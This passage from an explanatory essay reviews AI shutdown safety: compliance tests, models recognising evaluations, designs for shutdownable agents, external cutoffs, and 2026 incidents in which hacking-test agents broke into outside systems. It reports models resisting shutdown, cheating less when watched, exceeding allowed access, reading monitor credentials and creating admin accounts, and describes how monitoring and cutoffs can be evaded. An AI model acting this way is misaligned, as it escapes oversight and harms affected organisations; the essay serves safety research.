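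The tests also measure whether a model cooperates with being shut down. In Palisade's experiments, the model could reach the shutdown program, so the shutdown worked only if the model didn't interfere with it. ShutdownMod depended on cooperation even more directly. It counted a model as stopped when the model replied with the command to terminate, and didn't check whether any program had ended. A pass in either test shows that the model cooperated under those conditions, but not what would have happened if it hadn't.

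### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes change their behaviour in a test, unlike EBR-II's core, which was unaffected by the visitors watching it. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

The Google DeepMind experiments showed signs of this. In a third of the trials where Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures when Gemini was told in advance to accept the shutdown, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, and here it may have made it worse by suggesting that the puzzle was to get round the shutdown.

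More recent models show stronger signs of recognising tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's latest system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, it found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to correct the other results.

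Running the same test with and without a line announcing it is a direct way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of trials normally and in 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark that measures behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, it did not test shutdown, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, if shutdown behaviour shifted as much, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its failure rate by a factor of almost five.

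Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise by replaying real work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but only 0.79 for the replayed developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. Replaying real work therefore seems a clear improvement, although another model's estimate can't establish what the tested model recognised.

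A model can also pass a shutdown test because of how it reasons about its own training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 wrote that resisting shutdown was a pattern that "must NOT be reinforced". Its developers would want that conclusion, but a model that accepts shutdown because of what training might do to later versions could decide differently once it believed that training was over.

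### Trained behaviour as evidence

People often rely on behaviour they can't derive from physics, and if a model has stopped reliably across many situations, its operator has some reason to expect it to stop again. GPT-5.6-Sol's rates stayed low across three kinds of recording, six versions of the request and many points in the work. A general disposition to stop, acquired in training, explains this consistency much better than luck does.

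Thorstad makes a related argument about Palisade's larger study. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The study also used a single task, in which continuing to work would have harmed nobody, so a model that ignored a shutdown there might still accept one when lives were at stake. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the failures. It also applies to the successes, since stopping during a low-stakes task does not show that a model would stop when the stakes are high.

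One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that explicit instructions may only outweigh a model's reasoning that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, not remove it. Further training on long tasks could then strengthen that reasoning. Others thought a model trying to finish its task was enough to explain the results. The experiments don't settle this, but they suggest a use for repeated testing. Biyani and colleagues want developers to track how shutdown behaviour changes from one model to the next and to screen agents before release, and for this a test needs to be consistent more than conclusive. Their method cannot detect an agent that persuades its operator never to ask for a shutdown, because such an agent would score as fully compliant.

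A disposition to stop, whether it comes from ordinary training or from designing agents to accept shutdown, is also valuable as one of several layers of protection. If an agent ignored one stop request in 1,000 and a separate cutoff failed one time in 100, both would fail once in 100,000 attempts if the failures were independent. They might be independent if the agent had misread the request. But if it ignored the request in order to finish its task, it would have the same reason to interfere with the cutoff, and both could fail as often as once in 1,000 attempts.

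## AI agents designed to accept or seek shutdown

A cutoff is a much better backup if the agent has no reason to interfere with it. Several researchers have tried to remove any such reason by designing what the agent aims for or what it is uncertain about. Stopping such an agent would still depend on its cooperation. But if its design produced that cooperation as reliably as heating metal reduced power at EBR-II, willingness to stop might count as an inherent property of the agent.

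### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

An AI agent can have a reason to resist shutdown because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If the robot can disable its off switch without hindering the delivery, doing so raises its chance of success from 80% to 100%. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot would do this simply by choosing whatever best serves its goal, without any survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose goal is to cure a disease or calculate the digits of pi. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aim.

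The argument shows that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, but other reasons may outweigh it. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of those goals. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it found on a walk but drops it when told to.

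Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument more precise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent that has learned values that fit its training perfectly and then meets a situation unlike anything in that training. If its values would lead it to shut down there, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep returning to produces new values that fit the training equally well but lead it to stay on. If there are nine such states, at most one in ten of the sets of values that fit the training equally well would lead the agent to shut down.

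Thorstad replies that this calculation assumes training teaches an agent nothing about new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most possible values reveals little about what a particular agent will do. These are good reasons not to read the theorems as forecasts, but they don't remove the incentive, and a designer who can't inspect an agent's values has to allow for it.

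### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed removing the incentive to resist shutdown by making the agent uncertain about its goal. In their game, a robot tries to benefit a human but doesn't know exactly what the human values. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The payoff is zero if either of them switches the robot off.

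*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she declines, the result is zero. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

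The difference is 8 because asking spares Rob a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could do either good or harm. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because it learns from the human's choice whether the action would do good or harm.

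Neth objects that people's answers can mislead. Alice might lie or not know her own mind, or Rob might mishear her. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where she would like the hotel, and L the expected loss from the cases where she wouldn't, each weighted by its probability. Booking at once is worth G − L. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, so asking is better only when

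ε < L ÷ (G + L)

The table applies this to Russell's example, to a more confident Rob that Neth considers, and to one that is more confident still.

| Rob's beliefs about the booking's value | Book at once | Ask first, if Alice is always right | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

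In the last case, Rob would ask Alice first only if her answers were wrong less than about once in 10,000 times. An assistant usually becomes more confident as it learns what a person likes, so it has less reason to defer over time. Testing Rob only on its first day could therefore be misleading, just as it could be to test an RBMK reactor only when new, because the reactor's response to losing water changed as its fuel aged.

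Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a car with badly mistaken beliefs might also ignore a competent adult. Neth points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly. If people can make mistakes, designers must instead give the robot the right starting beliefs about those values, which is presumably just as hard.

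Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value, and that the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn about its goal only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that robots have new incentives to disable the switch when they and humans know different things, and that obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information, can backfire.

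In the game, an agent's reasoning can make it willing to stop, but nobody has shown that a language model reasons this way. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. Engineers checked the feedback equation for EBR-II against a real core, but the theorem has had no comparable test because no current language model is known to be the kind of agent it describes.

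### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything an agent does before it shuts down. A POST agent might prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it has no preference between an hour's work and two hours' work.

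For Thornley, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. The agent's preferences between shorter and longer jobs are incomplete rather than tied, because making the shorter job slightly better need not make the agent reliably choose it.

An agent that chose at random between stopping and resisting shutdown would be alarming. Thornley responds that a competent agent in the real world never treats the length of its run as certain, since each action only makes some lengths more likely than others. With some further assumptions, a POST agent is then "neutral", meaning that it never gives up anything just to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley compares it to a customer getting a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference among the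 flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

Thornley illustrates neutrality with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

- If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip. There is a 90% chance that it then stops and a 10% chance that it continues and makes two more.
- If it resists, it makes no paperclips at first because it is busy resisting. There is then a 10% chance that it stops and a 90% chance that it continues and makes two.

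Resisting shutdown yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields more in both a short run (one paperclip versus none) and a long run (three versus two), so the agent allows it even though its only goal is a bad one.

This depends on the agent having to give something up to resist shutdown. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site. Thornley thinks having several separate ways to shut the agent down would deal with such accidents. An agent might also start other agents that aren't neutral. Thornley argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that building a different kind of agent would be difficult and easy to notice. But current AI agents can already start helper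 programs, which needn't share their preferences. An agent that stopped willingly but left such helpers running would not have reached a safe end state.

Neutrality could also make agents less useful. Thorstad describes a game in which an agent can press a button to get more time to collect coins. A POST agent presses it only some of the time, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring, so the loss has no upper limit. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still invest for the long term. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or, if it keeps running, $3 later. If it weights short and long runs equally, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

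But with those weights, it would also invest if it were 99% likely to shut down before the $3 arrived. The investment would then earn three cents on average instead of a dollar. Designers could choose different weights in training, but a neutral agent would not adjust them as the probability of shutdown changed.

### The experiments on neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents on grids of up to 25 squares, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent played 32 rounds on the same grid without remembering earlier rounds. The team multiplied its reward in round i by

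0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where a is the number of earlier rounds of the same length and k is the number of possible lengths. If an agent has chosen the long run in both of the first two rounds, another long run earns 90% of the normal reward and a short one earns 111%. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

On new grids, these agents chose between short and long runs fairly evenly. They also collected a share of the available coins that was 11% or 18% higher than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the training method. This measure counts only the coins available in the time an agent chose, so it leaves out the loss that concerns Thorstad.

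An updated account on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the experiments to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, then tested it on 500 prompts of a different kind, in which it could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely. The average probability of this choice fell from 62% to 30% in Qwen and from 42% to 23% in Llama. The choice was the most likely answer on more than half the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

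How well the training worked therefore depends partly on how an operator runs the model. If the operator always takes the most likely answer, the model would almost never choose to influence shutdown, but if answers are sampled in proportion to their probabilities, it would do so in 23% to 30% of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when neutrality allowed it, so it may have partly learned to avoid a type of answer. None of these prompts gave a model a real shutdown mechanism to interfere with. The experiments show that training can move a model's choices in the direction the theory predicts, which is encouraging for such an unusual preference, but they are far from showing that an agent will stop.

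Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest giving shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no amount of success at a task could compensate for disobeying them. This solves the problem in theory, but they acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Writing it into a prompt is much easier, but Palisade's results showed that a model may not follow it.

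### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests making shutdown an AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI would do useful work while it was too weak to shut itself down, but would shut itself down if it were dangerously capable.

Conitzer credits the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, whose *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) had already proposed a setup in which dangerous capabilities would give an AI access to a shutdown button. They also discussed letting an AI earn its shutdown by completing tasks. A 2016 model by Martin and colleagues included an agent that headed for a "death" state it could not leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that such an agent would shut down immediately if it could. Designers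 have to make shutdown hard to reach to get any work out of it.

Conitzer's design uses two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The AI works in the inner one and communicates with people through a limited channel, such as text messages. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the inner and outer sandboxes. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but deliberately make the inner one just weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it.

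To guard against unrestricted internet access, for example, designers could set up a public website and tell the AI that visiting it once will open the inner sandbox or shut the AI down at once. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier to solve than manipulating someone. An AI that gained either ability could reach its primary goal immediately and would have no reason to use the ability for anything else.

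The exact wording of the goal matters. An AI whose only goal was to shut down might destroy much else in the process, or first build other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. If its only goal was to press its shutdown button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to press it repeatedly. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, quickly and with little effect on anything else.

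### A theorem and its four assumptions

Conitzer also sketches a proof that this arrangement would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. It represents each system by a list of scores for its capabilities. For every dangerous list, it assumes that:

1. Some list with lower scores is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox, and so is every list above it.
2. Developers will at some point try a system between those two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
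3. That system will immediately break out and press the button.
4. Developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose a system is dangerous with scores of 8 for hacking and 4 for persuasion, but needs only 6 and 2 to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must first try an intermediate system, such as one with scores of 7 and 3. It escapes and shuts itself down, so they stop and nobody builds the system with 8 and 4. The theorem's logic is simple, and Conitzer offers it mainly to show how much has to go right.

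The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. They might overlook one, or make the inner sandbox so strong that an AI able to manipulate people through its text channel still could not reach the button. The second assumption fails if capabilities jump, because developers who go straight from scores of 5 and 2 to 8 and 4 get no warning.

The third assumption is that the AI has learned the intended goal. Conitzer notes that a model trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way. This closely resembles the tendency to finish tasks that Palisade suspected in language models. A more speculative worry is that the AI might first help similar systems shut down, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it.

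The fourth assumption is about how people respond to shutdowns. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, which is like screwing down a safety valve because it keeps opening. Conitzer accepts that restarting could be reasonable after a careful investigation, but thinks repeated restarts would eventually go wrong.

An AI that seeks shutdown could cause problems even if it behaved as intended. If people came to depend on it for years before it managed to shut itself down, its sudden loss could do great harm, so Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. The AI might also waste time trying to shut itself down when it should be working, though Conitzer expects that designers could make it give up quickly. It might even misbehave on purpose so that its operators would switch it off.

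Despite its name, Conitzer's "safety valve" is, in reactor terms, an active safety system with the AI itself as the controller. The AI has to notice that it can escape, decide to do so and then press a button, whereas steam pressure lifts a relief valve directly.

### AI without goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and colleagues go further. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. If it worked as intended, it would have no plan for shutdown to interrupt, and so no incentive to resist. But it could not carry out a long task unaided, such as answering a company's email, because a person or another program would have to act on each answer. If that program repeatedly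 queried it for the command that would best achieve some goal, then ran that command, the combined system would be an agent and could again have an incentive to resist shutdown. Conitzer adds that an AI that only answers questions might still be able to manipulate the people who read its answers.

### Can a learned goal be an inherent property?

Of these designs, Bengio's comes closest to what the IAEA means by inherent safety, since it tries to eliminate one hazard through its basic concept. The others produce agents that could resist shutdown but give them reasons not to. The comparison with EBR-II fails here because those reasons have to come from training.

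Steel expands when heated without any training, but an AI model has to learn its goals. A learned goal may be absent because the training didn't fully work, as with the 30% that remained in Qwen. It may be distorted, like Llama's reluctance to influence shutdown even when neutrality allowed it. Later training may also change it. Cullen and colleagues did not test whether neutrality survives further training, but Qwen chose the longer run about 99.5% of the time before they trained it. More training that rewards finished tasks could plausibly push a model back towards that preference.

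A reactor's feedback can also change, as the RBMK showed, but engineers can keep measuring it directly, as the FFTF's staff did. Developers could likewise repeat a neutrality test after every round of training, but they would be measuring a model's answers rather than its goals, and the model might recognise the test.

Supporters can fairly argue that these designs don't have to be perfect. Cullen and colleagues describe POST as a failsafe for agents whose other values have turned out wrong, and Conitzer intends the shutdown goal to work alongside other methods. Halving the rate at which an agent interferes with its shutdown would be worthwhile if it had few drawbacks. Thornley also has a reason to expect neutrality to succeed where other training fails. Trainers can easily observe the length of a run, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, whereas they often can't tell whether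 an agent has the right values. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. The failsafe will add little protection if neutrality tends to fail in agents whose values are wrong.

Some of the layers are also incompatible. An agent can't both lack any preference about when it stops and have stopping as its primary goal, so designers would have to choose between Thornley's proposal and Conitzer's. They would also have to decide how much performance to give up, as the HTR-PM's designers did when they accepted a much larger core for the same power. Thorstad argues that this loss may not be justified until there is better evidence that agents would resist shutdown when it mattered.

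Whether an agent is designed to accept shutdown or to seek it, engineers can't count its willingness to stop as part of its external cutoff. To learn what the cutoff can do without the agent's help, they would have to test it on an agent that tries to keep running, much as the EBR-II team tested the core without its normal loss-of-flow scrams.

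## Cutting off an AI system from outside: credentials, networks and electricity

An external cutoff must remove something the agent needs, such as its credentials, network connection or electricity. Different companies control each of these, and somebody has to persuade or compel them to act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally and quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

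### Six responses

Colgan and colleagues rank six responses from mildest to most drastic. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Response | Who must act | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
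| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlords | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
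| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Their main example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a data centre that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's name, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. The developer can't shut it down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines running it. The agent also sends the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

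The example is deliberately moderate. In a national catastrophe, officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles.

The other five responses depend on monitoring, which does not stop a system by itself. Colgan and colleagues also warn that several responses could fail together, because a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or interfere with the computers that would carry it out. It could also use false monitoring data to keep anyone from considering a shutdown.

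The analysis also assumes that the system cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can do this faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they think pulling the plug is unlikely to work. The white paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore applies only to an easier case, in which the authorities have a fixed target.

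### Data centres that left the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Northern Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centres, has had three such events since 2024. The first and the largest are the best documented.

The first began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a component failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC found that some data centres count voltage dips, and that three within a minute will typically switch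 them to backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another line. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) estimates that data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of what the regional grid was supplying, switched to backup power. They switched in two waves, because the first wave raised the grid voltage, which caused more data centres to switch. All of them returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports a second event of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025.

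Batteries take over almost instantly when the grid voltage dips and last long enough for generators to start. An engineer who designs these systems writes in Power Magazine that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

NERC found that in 2024 the data centres' own controls had disconnected all of the demand while the grid remained available, although Colgan and colleagues describe the grid connection as "severed". The events are strong evidence that backup power takes over reliably on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence about how long it would last after a deliberate cutoff, because staff could reconnect the data centres whenever they chose. Generators eventually run out of fuel, so disconnecting a building from the grid would probably stop the AI system, but perhaps much too late.

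Backup power is an active safety system designed to keep servers running when grid power is lost, so it counteracts the sixth response, which cuts that power. For a grid cutoff to work quickly, someone inside the building would have to disable the batteries and generators, and an operator willing to do that could switch off the servers instead.

Cutting the power can also do harm. The sudden loss of demand in July 2026 pushed up voltage and frequency across the grid, and PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. Cutting power to a single building would affect the grid far less, but in a shared data centre it could also stop other companies' machines.

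### Who may give the order

Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting power from the grid is a weak fallback at best. A judge could order a data centre operator to act, but that takes time. An order to disconnect the network would have to reach many companies, under laws that nobody has used for this purpose. Frazier (2026) adds in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who may order a shutdown, what the order would switch off and when it would be justified.

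*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several "kill switch" bills that members of Congress have introduced since July 2026. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

Existing electricity rules offer little help in cutting off an AI system. NERC's reliability standards don't yet apply to data centres, though federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by the end of 2026. The standards are meant to protect the grid, and PJM's main complaint is that data centres disconnect too readily. The draft rules would require only sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection to register. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a rogue agent could be operating in a much smaller, unregistered building.

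### RAND's emergency planning

The research organisation RAND has treated loss of control as an emergency planning problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition because it excludes deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns, cases where the authorities can order a responsible owner to act.

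Somani and colleagues' recommendations include stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design. Both are sensible, but they mainly help before an emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, argues that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher proposes separate plans for containing the system and for making infrastructure and institutions more resilient to it.

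Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, is more optimistic about stopping a system in one place. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. Doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible, but Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. The larger problem may be that companies have little incentive to use a switch, since they lose money and competitive advantage when they shut down a system.

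### How OpenAI stopped its agents

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how local cutoffs worked. In both, a company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards off, and the agents reached systems outside the test. The companies ran the tests themselves or with a partner they could contact, so they didn't need a court order to stop the tests.

OpenAI's technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face includes a detailed timeline.

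| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access | Incident leaders still didn't know of the message board or its significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they need not stop it |
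| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, and responders found that it had been under attack | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
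| 20 July | Investigators connected their agents to the break-in | They blocked the test entirely and removed accounts and programs the agents had created |
| 23–29 July | After reporting all work with this family of models shut down, staff found one more version running | They shut it down on 29 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face could lock the intruders out, but it couldn't switch off agents running on OpenAI's machines, and it didn't yet know whose model was involved. OpenAI began stopping the active tests six days later.

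The slowest part of OpenAI's response was human judgement. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and responders correctly identified the test responsible but decided to let it run. The company did not begin its lasting shutdown until 22 days later. The July repairs were only a partial stop, and agents regained internet access within a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

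Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first action to stop the runs. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the weekend of the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That averages about six a minute over 48 hours. At the same rate, agents could take almost 2,000 more actions during a delay as long as the one on 19 July.

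During that delay, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. As Colgan and colleagues warned, a system that can tamper with its own monitor could disable the first link in the chain. Three minutes before responders began stopping the test, the agents solved the hacking challenge it had set them.

Stopping the runs did not make OpenAI's systems safe. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and end six programs that models had created, then rebuild much of the affected infrastructure.

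### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had not noticed at the time, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach.

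Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review. That was a quick response to the discovery, but the command came too late to affect the incidents themselves, which had ended in three different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs. In each, it recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The public site's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour.
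- An internal test model realised that it had broken into a real company's system and stopped of its own accord.

The test model's decision was the only cooperative stop in the three incidents. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. An older Anthropic model kept going, so nobody should have relied on the agent to stop.

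These are the companies' own accounts of their failures, though OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and both companies involved METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In early August, OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests, and on the same day the UK's AI safety institute also reported agents escaping (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

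### Which links has anyone practised?

All six of Colgan and colleagues' responses lead to commanded stops, as did OpenAI's response on 19 July. Commanded stops do not need the AI system's cooperation, but they do need equipment and people who can notice the problem, agree on what it means, reach whoever controls the machines, stop every copy and clear up what remains. Any of these steps that has not been practised in a drill will first be tested in an emergency.

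Participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises rehearse the decision by playing senior members of the US National Security Council and recommending a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, a robot insurgency. Such exercises can expose disagreements about who should act, but participants don't have to find a server or switch it off.

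Practice with the equipment is much harder to find. One finding in The Future Society's (2026) summary of a roundtable on serious AI incidents is headed "Response capacity exists on paper only". There seems to be no public record of a drill in which a court, a utility and a data centre operator cut off a running AI system together. Backup power, by contrast, has had three large unplanned tests in Virginia and worked each time.

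OpenAI's staff have carried out several steps in a shutdown, but only during a real incident. They revoked credentials, ended programs and locked away a model's files, and found that their first count of running versions had missed one. The company plans to check regularly that its security controls work, using automated probes. It is also developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. A useful drill would start a harmless agent without telling the on-call staff, then measure the time until its last copy stopped. EBR-II's engineers likewise tested their scram from full power before they relied on it as a backup.

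OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show, within 30 minutes of receiving one of the most serious alerts, that it was a false alarm. The alerts come from monitors that now examine models' written reasoning and actions, and the goal is to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, since staff had already dismissed one in June, but under the new rule they would need a much better reason to let the test continue.

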